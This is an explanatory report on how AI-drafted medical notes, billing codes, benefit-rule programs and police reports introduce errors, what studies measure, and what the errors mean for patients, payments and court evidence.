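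Speech recognition software then produces a transcript by choosing words that fit the sound and the patterns it has learned from other speech. Noise, interruptions and unfamiliar accents make this harder. Kuhn cites research on home-care visits in which the software transcribed Black patients less accurately than white patients. Some scribes also label who is speaking, and a wrong label can turn a doctor's question into a patient's statement. In the 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

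Finally, a language model writes the note from the transcript, following formatting instructions. It selects facts, condenses them and puts them under headings, and it can draw wrong conclusions. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, a doctor describes a patient who said she could try eating more meat for protein. The scribe wrongly recorded that she was a vegetarian.

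Most errors seem to start in this last stage. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes. Four of the scribes provided transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note. Only about a fifth of those errors, or roughly three per note, reached it, yet the five scribes' notes averaged 16.4 errors each. The language models apparently corrected many misheard words from context but introduced more errors of their own. Drug names were a partial exception, since many medication errors seemed to begin with a misheard word.

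The worst error in that experiment involved a simulated patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor said the patient needed immediate admission and a specific antibiotic. The free scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

### How many doctors use scribes

Surveys suggest that more than a quarter of American doctors use AI for their notes. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports the results of the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which questioned 1,692 physicians early that year. It found that 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 28% used it to summarize patients' charts. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 29% used AI scribes or similar voice tools in January 2026, up from 20% in April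 2025.

Use is much higher in some places. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 70% of physicians were using scribes in 2026 (Medical Economics, *Take note*, 2026). But many doctors who have a scribe use it only for some patients. In a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, 1,809 had adopted a scribe (Pennic, *AI Scribes Deliver Modest EHR Time Savings Across 5 Major Health Systems*, 2026). Only 32% of the adopters used it for more than half of their visits (Mass General Brigham, *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*). A single patient's record may therefore contain both AI-drafted and human-written notes.

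### What accuracy studies have found

Ashok Reddy and colleagues, working with the US Veterans Health Administration, made the most direct comparison of AI and human notes. According to Federal Practitioner, they recorded actors in five simulated primary-care visits. Eleven AI scribes and three clinicians then wrote notes from each recording. Six raters scored the notes out of 50 without knowing which were AI-written.

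The human notes scored higher than the AI notes on all ten measures of quality, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from fabrication. The gap varied a lot between visits. The human notes averaged 38.4 points and the AI notes 32.8 for a patient with heart failure, compared with 43.8 and 20.3 for a patient with back pain, according to epocrates. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The AI notes did especially badly with noise and masks.

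The clinicians in this experiment weren't writing between appointments in a busy clinic, so their notes may have been better than usual. The researchers' contracts prevented them from comparing vendors, so the averages could hide one or two good scribes.

In the Davis pilot, doctors evaluated 356 of their own AI drafts from real visits. They reported an omission in 18% of the drafts, a fabrication in 11.5%, and in 9.3% something from the visit that the scribe had misreported or attributed to the wrong person. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctor thought an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One of these drafts had an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

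*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) found more errors in a simulation for MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area. (This was separate from Biro's test of replies to patients' messages.) Researchers turned 11 real consultations into scripts, and medical residents read the doctor's part while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. The residents then checked the drafts. They found 127 errors in 44 drafts, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 of the drafts had at least one.

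*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at comments that doctors at UCSF had sent through the scribe's app. Doctors had commented on only 467 of 50,123 visits. After removing comments such as feature requests, the researchers classed 390 as related to safety. Of those, 72 concerned medication errors, such as wrong doses, misspelled drug names or unclear instructions for reducing a dose.

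### Why the error rates differ

These studies give figures from under 1% to 70%, but they count different things.

| Study | Visits | Who looked for errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 50,123 real visits | Doctors who chose to comment | A comment on 0.9% of visits |
| Davis pilot | 356 real visits | The doctor who saw the patient | A quality concern in 32% of drafts |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated visits, five scribes | Researchers with a checklist | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong |
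| Biro and colleagues | 11 scripted visits, two scribes | Residents who had read the doctor's part | An error in 70% of drafts |

Dai and colleagues treat the comments behind the UCSF figure as a sign that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. They do so because 415 of the 470 doctors never commented, one doctor sent 151 of the 467 comments, and doctors can correct a mistake without reporting it.

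The Davis doctors judged their drafts against what they remembered, usually on the same day, and counted a missing fact as an omission only if they would have included it themselves. A checklist is stricter because any listed fact missing from the draft counts as an omission. The Davis doctors were also volunteers, who may have liked the technology more than most doctors do. But they knew their patients, so they could better judge which omissions mattered.

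Definitions of serious harm also vary, so the 5.3% of drafts at Davis can't be compared directly with the average of three errors per visit that Anderson and colleagues found. The Davis figure includes only the top two levels of a six-level scale, while Anderson and colleagues counted errors with the potential for moderate to severe harm. They also included a free scribe that did much worse than the four commercial ones.

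The age of the tools may explain some of the difference. The Davis drafts date from the summer of 2024, and Anderson and colleagues finished testing in February 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, though Fox and colleagues still reported in their 2026 papers a verified failure in nearly a third of the notes from three commercial scribes.

The studies' findings are much more consistent on the type of error. Omissions were the most common problem at Davis, and they made up 69% of the errors in the MedStar simulation and about 76% in Anderson and colleagues' test.

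### Human notes have errors too

A scribe that makes errors in 30% of its notes could still be an improvement if doctors working alone make errors in a larger share of theirs. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found errors in between 4.8% and 71% of signed notes produced with automatic dictation. That range is about as wide as the one for scribes, so the figures can't show which method is safer.

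*AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026), an editorial in a medical informatics journal, points out that tired and overloaded doctors also make mistakes, some of which scribes may prevent. Some UCSF doctors also said that scribes may prevent mistakes, because they no longer had to type and listen at once. The kinds of error differ too, since a doctor may lose concentration for a moment, while a scribe doesn't tire but may state as fact a symptom that nobody mentioned.

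Whether AI notes leave out more than human ones seems to depend on the kind of information. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Notes written with an AI scribe contained more about psychiatric symptoms than notes written with a human scribe or no scribe. But *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a before-and-after study, found that AI notes recorded fewer symptom variables, even though they were generally longer. Based on interviews, the study attributed this to physical examinations that doctors hadn't described aloud in enough detail. The shortfall remained even after the doctors added findings by hand.

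These results are compatible. The recording includes a patient's remarks about sleep or worry, some of which a doctor typing from memory might leave out. But if the doctor examines the patient in silence, the recording contains no findings from the examination for the scribe to use.

### When an interpreter makes the mistake

A note that accurately records what an interpreter said can still mislead its next reader if the interpreter made a mistake. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five visits in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Of these, 11 appeared in the notes of one AI scribe and 12 in the notes of another. Errors in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes far more often than errors in interpreting the doctor's.

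A doctor who spoke no Spanish would also have written down most of the errors about what the patient said, so the AI scribes weren't necessarily worse than a person. One scribe did better in places. When the interpreter left out that a child was wheezing, the scribe picked it up from the original Spanish.

In another visit, the doctor told the patient to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote every six hours, which the study counts as a success because the interpreter's error did not enter the note. But a real patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction, and anyone who read the note later would assume the patient had heard the right one.

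The interpreter also left out the first half of a question about black stools and bright red blood. The patient answered no about the red blood, and both scribes recorded a denial of both symptoms. Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding, so a later doctor might rule out bleeding based on an answer the patient never gave. The study counts this as a carried-over error but describes it as borderline.

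### Where the signed note goes

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro call scribes a "gateway technology" because later clinicians and software have to work with what scribes record. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of scribes in England, explains that these tools can also write referral and discharge letters and fill in parts of the health record. If a scribe produces a note and a referral letter from the same transcript, both may contain the same mistake, and a surgeon would not find it by comparing them.

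Doctors also reuse old notes themselves. Many record systems let them begin today's note with the text of the last one, a practice called copying forward. Sorin and Klang cite a 2017 review by Tsou and colleagues of copying and pasting as evidence that electronic records spread errors this way long before AI scribes. AI scribes add a new source of errors that people can copy into later notes.

Once a note is signed, fabrications and omissions affect the record differently. If the doctor at Davis had signed the draft that wrongly mentioned diabetes, the diagnosis could have moved into the patient's problem list, then into later notes and a disease registry. Someone could remove it at any later visit, but each copy would make it look better established. With a hypothetical 10% chance of removal at each visit, the diagnosis would still be there after five visits in 59% of cases.

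When a note omits something, later clinicians have no text to copy or delete. If a note leaves out breathlessness, as the knee patient's did, the next clinician may ask about it anyway, and then the omission does no harm. But the clinician may instead assume that breathing was normal because the note doesn't mention it.

An error is also easier to correct when the fact is recorded somewhere else. A wrong dose may be repeated in the next medication list, but a pharmacist can check it against the prescription. The reason for a treatment is often only in the note. Sorin and Klang warn that if the scribe leaves it out, a later clinician may continue the treatment without knowing why it began.

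Handoffs, in which one team passes a patient to another, carry a similar risk because the new team may have little time to reassess the patient from scratch. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of handoff notes from emergency doctors to hospital teams. Raters found the AI-generated notes less useful and less safe than the doctors' own, although none of the AI's errors posed a critical risk.

AI may then summarize a note that AI wrote. More than a quarter of the doctors in the American Medical Association's survey already use AI for chart summaries. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports on a study that linked scribes to longer notes. A longer note may preserve a detail that a busy doctor would have left out, but it also makes the next reader more likely to rely on a summary. The summary can leave out that same detail.

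Even the doctor who saw the patient may later be hardly better able than a stranger to notice that something in the note is wrong. According to Medical Economics (2026), a review of ambient scribes mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who did not recognize their own notes or did not remember the patient at the next visit.

### The argument for measuring after signing

In a February 2026 editorial introducing a collection of studies on scribes, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro accept that scribes probably save time and that their notes are often reasonably good. But they say evidence is missing on how patients fare when doctors use scribes, compared with other ways of taking notes. They argue that makers have little commercial reason to publish safety data, because many scribes fall outside medical device rules and no regulator demands it.

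The editorial also warns that doctors who stop writing notes might make different decisions, even if every draft were perfect. Writing a note is part of how a doctor thinks, because it means deciding what matters and testing possible explanations. The editorial's evidence is a report on an AI drafting tool used before anesthesia, in which experts judged that about one in six drafts would harm clinical decision-making. That figure is high, but it is the experts' opinion of the drafts, not a record of what doctors did.

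Sorin and Klang replied to this editorial in an August 2026 commentary. They agree with its main point and call for following errors after the doctor signs. They add that a study that stops at the draft can't show how an error grows or disappears as people reuse the note.

This seems right, and it wouldn't necessarily count against scribes. If later clinicians nearly always caught a certain kind of mistake, a scribe that often made it might be safer than its draft scores suggest. A scribe that made few errors could be more dangerous if those errors tended to be in medication plans that other people follow without question.

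Tracing errors through a year of care is difficult in practice, though. A researcher needs a recording of the visit to know whether a note was right, and Kuhn writes that practices on keeping recordings vary. Patients may not want anyone to keep one for years. Vendors also update their models often, so the scribe that made the errors might no longer be in use by the time the study ends. Tests of drafts are quicker, and a hospital will still need them when it chooses a product or receives an update.

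A fair comparison with human notes would be harder still, because visits with a scribe often leave a recording and ordinary visits usually don't. Checking only recorded visits would reveal the AI's mistakes but miss the doctors' own, making scribes look worse than they are. Sorin and Klang don't propose a comparison group. A hospital could create one by recording, with consent, a sample of visits in which doctors write their notes as usual.

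### Has a scribe's error changed anyone's care?

An error in a signed note has probably affected a patient's treatment, given how many doctors use scribes and how many faulty drafts the studies found. But very few studies check for this, and none of the accuracy studies above traced an error from a signed note to a patient's treatment. Three of them used simulated visits, so there was no treatment to affect. The Davis doctors rated the harm an error might have caused if nobody had corrected it. The UCSF comments came from doctors who had noticed the problem.

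Taylor Anderson, who led the test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined the edited note that goes into the record. The general-practice study is a partial exception because it counted symptoms after doctors had added to the notes, but it did not track how those notes were used in later care.

The study of psychiatric symptoms comes closest to measuring an effect on care. The AI-scribed notes recorded more symptoms, but those visits had 17% lower odds of leading to a psychiatric referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription than visits in the same period without a scribe (95% confidence interval 5% to 28%). Visits with a human scribe showed no significant difference.

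This fits Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's worry that doctors who don't write their own notes may think less about what is in them. There are other explanations. The researchers matched the visits on patient features, but doctors who choose to use an AI scribe may also treat fewer psychiatric problems themselves. Fewer prescriptions could even be good if some of those written in visits without a scribe were unnecessary. The study doesn't show that any note was wrong or that any patient did worse. Randomly assigning scribes to visits would account for the differences between doctors. Researchers could then listen to the recordings of patients who mentioned low mood and received no treatment, and check whether the doctor had decided against it or had never taken in what the scribe wrote.

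## Billing codes and software that determine payment or eligibility

"Coding" can mean assigning standard codes to a patient's diagnoses and treatment, or writing a computer program. AI helps with both. They are usually supporting tasks, but they can affect what people receive, because insurers pay according to billing codes and a program written by an AI assistant may determine who gets food aid.

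### How a note becomes a payment

After a visit, a medical coder reads the signed note and chooses codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services the clinician provided. Software that suggests these codes is already widespread, and newer tools may assign them without a coder, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short review by the US Government Accountability Office.

Fee-for-service insurance pays doctors for each visit or procedure, and it pays more for a more complex visit. American doctors bill ordinary office visits at levels up to 5. The level can depend on the length of the visit or on three elements: the problems addressed, the data reviewed and the risk of the treatment. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the criteria, which require two of the three elements to support the level. If a note leaves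 out test results that the doctor reviewed, the visit may drop a level.

Diagnosis codes matter more in Medicare Advantage, where private plans provide Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. The government pays each plan a monthly amount per member, which rises with the member's risk score. ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), from the US health department's policy office, explains that these scores come from the diagnosis codes providers submit. This method, called risk adjustment, is meant to pay plans fairly for covering sicker people.

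In an example with invented figures, a plan receives $1,000 a month multiplied by a patient's risk score. A 72-year-old woman has a score of 0.9, so the plan gets $10,800 a year for her. Her doctor says her cough might be chronic lung disease and orders a test. The AI draft of the visit note lists chronic lung disease as a diagnosis, the doctor signs the note, and a coder enters the code. If that adds 0.3 to her score, the plan gets $14,400 the next year, which is $3,600 too much.

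Coders aren't allowed to code a suspected diagnosis in outpatient risk adjustment, but this coder can't tell from the note that the doctor was unsure. AI drafts may often leave out this kind of uncertainty. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final notes. Clinicians added words of uncertainty to the AI's text more often than they removed them, according to *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), an HCC Buddy article for medical coders. The comparison can't show how many overconfident statements the clinicians left unchanged.

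Now suppose the woman also has long-standing heart failure, and the draft omits it. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) points out that a coder can't code a condition that isn't in the note. If no other visit that year records the heart failure, the plan loses money for a condition that is expensive to treat. If both conditions add 0.3, the two errors cancel out, and a check of the plan's total payments would find nothing wrong. But the woman's record would still list a disease she may not have and omit her heart failure.

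A quality measure might also use the codes to count how many patients with lung disease had a breathing test, and a researcher might use them to select patients with heart failure from insurance claims. Both would misclassify this woman. An insurer might refuse to cover a heart drug because her record shows no heart failure. ASPE says that some AI tools already compare medical summaries with insurers' criteria. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, which began in January 2026, technology companies use AI to help review whether certain treatments are medically necessary. These AI tools may therefore review records that another AI partly wrote.

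### Whether scribes raise payments

Coding intensity measures how many diagnoses, and how high a level of service, providers record for similar patients. Advisory Board (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, head of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers all privately agree that AI scribes increase it. Published estimates of the effect vary a lot.

Researchers at UCSF compared 698 physicians who adopted AI scribes with 867 who did not, across nearly 1.2 million visits. They found that adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units per week, an increase of 5.8%. Medicare uses these units to price doctors' work. Part of the increase came from seeing about 0.8 more patients a week. The change per visit was only 0.04 units, and the whole increase was worth about $3,044 per physician a year, according to Digital Health Insights.

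*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found a much larger effect in a network of six hospitals. Access to an AI scribe raised physicians' relative value units by about 20% a month. Physicians had five or six more appointments a month and billed about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. They kept 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged, and kept more of it as they gained experience. The scribe also drew on earlier notes and existing diagnoses, so an old diagnosis might enter a new note without anyone mentioning it.

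Aslim and colleagues conclude that the extra high-level visits reflect more complete recording of the care doctors delivered, not higher coding intensity. But fuller notes could also raise the billing level of visits that were no more complex than before, which would be higher coding intensity even if the notes were accurate.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports that the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that adopted scribes. The increase was 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new patients. The study had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Trilliant Health's earlier research found that the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% in physician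 offices generally between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase might have happened without scribes. One of the researchers said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the systems had adopted scribes at different times and that the researchers were looking for a broad signal.

Providers tend to say that higher codes reflect work doctors always did but failed to record. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, agree that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how complex a decision was. They cite a study at Texas Oncology in which scribes raised the number of recorded diagnoses per visit from 3.0 to 4.1. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, the Trilliant researcher adds that some doctors may have underbilled for fear of breaking the law against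 false claims.

Insurers suspect upcoding, which means billing for sicker patients or more complex care than the facts support. Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes claims for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimated that rising coding intensity accounted for about a fifth of a 9% increase in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. The estimate doesn't show that scribes were responsible, and it covers hospital stays, while the studies above mostly concern outpatient visits.

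Both sides could be partly right. Suppose doctors used to record two thirds of their patients' conditions, and insurers set their rates accordingly. If a scribe helps doctors record all of them accurately, nobody has upcoded, but insurers pay more for the same patients and the same care. Better records might still lead to earlier treatment, in which case insurers would get some benefit from the extra spending.

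Auditors need to know what happened in a visit to tell accurate codes from inflated ones. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky recommend random audits that compare recordings with signed notes. Trilliant Health says the evidence for such audits exists because scribes create a digital record of every visit. But the hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings for only 30 days, and GAO warns that some tools may not store them. An insurer that questions a claim two months later may have only the note to check.

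Insurers have already begun to cut payments. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky. A doctor who doesn't use a scribe can lose money this way too, especially if their notes are accurate but brief. UCSF found that scribes did not increase denied claims, but that result may not reflect such cuts, because an insurer can pay less for a claim without denying it.

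GAO concludes that the effect on health spending is uncertain and that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy. The one accuracy figure in its review, more than 95% for coding software at a five-hospital system, comes from a developer. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is studying how scribes affect coding intensity and spending.

### Turning benefit rules into programs

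A coding assistant can help write a game, and it can also help write the program that decides who gets benefits. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) calls such code the "effective" policy because it is what citizens experience in everyday life, regardless of the written rules.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested whether GPT-4o could write a program for one small part of Georgia's food assistance rules, the part that determines who must register for work. The researchers gave the model an excerpt from the state's manual that contained everything it needed. Given a simple request, the model wrote a program that gave wrong results and sometimes crashed. Given detailed instructions, it wrote a program that was partly correct.

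The researchers also had the model summarize the rules, outline the program in plain language and then write it. This staged approach did worse than the detailed instructions because errors built up from one stage to the next. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register but left out the exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline exempted all caregivers without checking whom they cared for. The final program didn't run, a failure somebody would notice. If it had run with the wrong exemption, the error would have been harder to notice because the answers would have been believable.

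GPT-4o is an old model, and programs improve greatly when software can check them against known answers. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models turn tax forms and their instructions into programs. The best model alone was only 66% accurate. When the researchers' system compared the programs' results with human-prepared tax returns and repaired the errors, accuracy reached 100% on 51 returns it had not used for the repairs. Tax forms already set out much of the calculation, though, and a benefits agency would need a similar set of correct answers to use this method.

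Those answers shouldn't come only from the person who interpreted the rules. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) studied programs written by four language models to decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae graded the programs against Bae's own reading of the law and against 10,901 yearly records of the status companies had disclosed. Giving the models the right legal provisions seemed to improve scores less when Bae graded against the companies' records. That result is exploratory and partly due to the study's design, but it suggests that a program can score well just because it matches the grader's interpretation of the law.

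Bae's own program agreed with 83% to 86% of the records at first, and with 89% to 90% after Bae added a transitional rule. The rule let companies that had qualified under an old law keep their status until March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits. A programmer who read only the main text of the law would have missed it. Benefit reforms often protect existing claimants similarly, so an agency should include such people in its tests. It could check the results against past decisions, but some of those will contain officials' mistakes. Decisions upheld on appeal would be more reliable, but there are far fewer of them.

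A wrong rule in a program affects everyone in the same situation, not only the claimants of one caseworker who misread the rule. But an agency that finds the mistake in the program can correct it once and recheck every case.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia used AI to help write a script to find contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and had no experience in health care or government. He finished the first version on his second day on the job, according to ProPublica (2025). The script sent the contracts to an older OpenAI model, which labeled more than 2,000 of them "MUNCHABLE", meaning the VA could do without them.

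The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. ProPublica's analysis of the prompts showed that the model was instructed to spare direct patient care, but that other important terms were left undefined. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model found no details about the contract, assumed the work was administrative and marked it for cancellation.

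ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This doesn't prove that the script caused the cancellations. According to ProPublica, Lavingia and the VA said that staff had reviewed everything on the list, and Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code. It is unclear how thorough the review was. In an earlier round of cuts, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported.

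Most of the reported errors came from the old model, the vague prompts and the missing pages, so the script would probably have made them even if Lavingia had written all the code himself. The case is therefore fairly weak evidence about AI-written code. But AI assistance did help one person build, in two days, a tool that influenced decisions about thousands of contracts.

### Is the finished program an "AI system"?

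The EU AI Act treats software that evaluates eligibility for public benefits as high-risk only if it is an AI system, meaning it infers from its input how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes from this definition systems that automatically carry out operations based on "rules defined solely by natural persons."

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) likewise exclude software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules without using AI techniques, such as a database filter. They would presumably also exclude a program that a person writes to refuse anyone earning more than €1,400 a month. But the guidelines include expert systems, which reason from knowledge that human experts have encoded, so software isn't excluded merely because people wrote its rules. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines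 on AI systems* (2025) says the guidelines magnify the preamble's contradictions about human-defined rules.

The guidelines don't discuss rules written by AI. Suppose an official asks a coding assistant to turn a benefits law into a program, and the finished program only compares incomes with fixed limits. A claimant could argue that the program is an AI system because people did not "solely" define its rules. The European Commission also says that inference can occur while a system is being built, and that basic data processing involves no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage of the system's life.

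The agency could reply that the coding assistant, a separate system, did the inferring. The finished program does exactly what it would do if a person had typed the same lines. This seems the stronger argument if officials checked and approved every rule, since otherwise two identical programs would have different legal statuses. It is less convincing if nobody read the code, because no person really decided what the rules should be. As with the draft on high-risk systems, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

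If the agency is right, the program that evaluates eligibility isn't an AI system, and the coding assistant is one but doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. None of the Act's high-risk duties would then apply to the program. The European Commission accepts in its 2026 draft that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act. The VA script would be easier to classify because it used a language model to judge each contract. It would be an AI system under the EU definition, though probably not a high-risk one, since canceling a supplier's contract isn't a listed use.

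The definition also causes disputes about statistical software. The guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression, a common method for estimating probabilities. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the Act does cover this method when an agency uses it to evaluate eligibility for benefits.

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a fixed-rule program that refuses benefits without human involvement, whether or not the program counts as AI. But the GDPR doesn't contain the AI Act's detailed requirements for testing, documentation and logs. Without those requirements, an agency may depend on complaints to discover mistakes. People who lose benefits may appeal, but people the program wrongly exempts from a requirement have little reason to report the mistake.

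## Police reports and social-work records used as evidence

Companies sell AI to police forces and social services as a way to reduce paperwork, but much of that paperwork is also used as evidence. A judge may rely on a police report to decide whether to hold a suspect in jail, and a council may rely on a social worker's notes to decide whether a child is safe at home.

### How Draft One turns audio into a report

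Draft One is a report-writing program from Axon, a leading American supplier of police body cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worked out how it operates from user manuals and public records. A variant of ChatGPT writes a narrative from the camera's audio, not its video. The draft has bracketed gaps, which the officer can fill with observations or simply delete. The officer corrects the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the department's records system. A police spokesman in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers there typically paste the draft into Word and edit it there first.

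Like an AI scribe, the program misses anything that nobody says aloud. In Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026), an assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, says that officers have adapted by stating their observations aloud, and that this makes reports more accurate. That may be true, but an officer who says "he's reaching for something" for the recording is also adding an interpretation, which the draft may present as fact.

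The program can also misinterpret the audio. Because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, a draft in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). That error is obvious, but EFF raises the more troubling possibility that a person says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, and the draft records it as agreement or even a confession.

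### From the report to a conviction

Suppose an officer tells a teenager, "The owner says this bike was stolen on Tuesday, and I think you knew that." He says "yeah" and starts to explain that he bought it from a friend, but a passing truck drowns him out. The draft reads, "He confirmed that he knew the bike was stolen." The officer remembers the "yeah" and signs the report.

A prosecutor reads the report and files a charge. At the first hearing, a judge uses it to decide whether there is probable cause, meaning enough reason to believe the defendant committed the crime. The judge may also use it to decide whether to release him before trial. The apparent confession makes his position look weak, so his lawyer may advise him to accept a plea bargain, in which he pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. If he does, there will be no trial where someone might play the recording. If he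 goes to trial instead, the officer may reread the report before testifying. The report could also come up years later if the defendant sues the police for wrongful arrest.

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that AI drafting could distort this whole sequence. Legal tests such as probable cause depend on facts an officer has written down, and in many cases the report is the only official account of what happened. Ferguson is especially worried about minor crimes, because the police often do little further investigation and no grand jury examines the evidence. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, similarly notes in a review of his work that a police report can affect the charges, the plea offer and the sentence.

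Ferguson worries that a language model may fill gaps in the facts or the legal reasoning. Drunk-driving reports often mention slurred speech, for example, so a model might add it to an account of a driver who spoke clearly. That detail could supply the legal reason for an arrest, and an officer who reads the draft a few hours later might come to believe it.

Officers working without AI also use stock phrases, misremember conversations and sometimes lie. A draft based on a recording could quote people more accurately than an officer could from memory. There is also usually a video to check the report against, which most clinics don't have for a consultation. Ferguson's argument is therefore strongest when nobody watches the video. These are likely to be minor cases, because an overworked defense lawyer has little time to review hours of footage for a client who could go home that day by pleading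 guilty.

### Does AI save officers time?

Axon advertises that Draft One halves the time it takes to write a report. The main controlled test, a 2024 study of the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that it saved no time, according to the Daily Press. The criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams and colleagues gave only some officers access to the program, then compared the times at which officers started and filed their reports.

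A 2025 follow-up, also from the University of South Carolina, found that patrol officers and supervisors perceived improvements in both time and quality. The two results could both be right, because editing a draft may feel easier than writing one even if it takes just as long, and because the 2024 study tested an early version of the program. But only the 2024 study measured speed directly, using time stamps.

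Departments' experiences with these tools vary widely. Anchorage tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). The sergeant in Heber City says that AI report-writing saves six to eight hours a week. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers spent seven months testing Form One, a different Axon tool that fills in names, addresses and similar details on forms. One officer wrote that, because of errors, a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. Form One's errors don't show that Draft One is unreliable, although Techdirt infers this because Form One is the simpler tool. The two tools do different jobs, and Form One was still in development.

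There is less evidence on whether AI makes the reports better. The ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, describes a newer study in which researchers recruited 92 officers ranked sergeant or above to help assess the quality of AI-assisted reports and reports officers wrote themselves. The ACLU counts the study among the evidence that the technology's benefits "may be illusory". It also cites customers who said Axon's product did worse with long interviews, car chases, traffic accidents and loud places. If those customers are right, the drafts could look good on average but be least reliable in complicated cases, where the report may matter most.

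### Why nobody can see the first draft

EFF found that Axon designed Draft One to discard the AI's original draft when an officer finishes a report and closes the window. An Axon product manager explained at a public roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. American prosecutors often have to give the defense relevant evidence, which could include a stored draft.

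Another Axon employee argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every version either. EFF rejects the comparison because only one person writes in a word processor, whereas Draft One adds text from a second source. EFF has the better argument. A sentence the officer wrote and then deleted may show only that they found clearer wording. But if the AI wrote "he confirmed" and the officer left it in, the defense would want to know that the officer may never have chosen those words.

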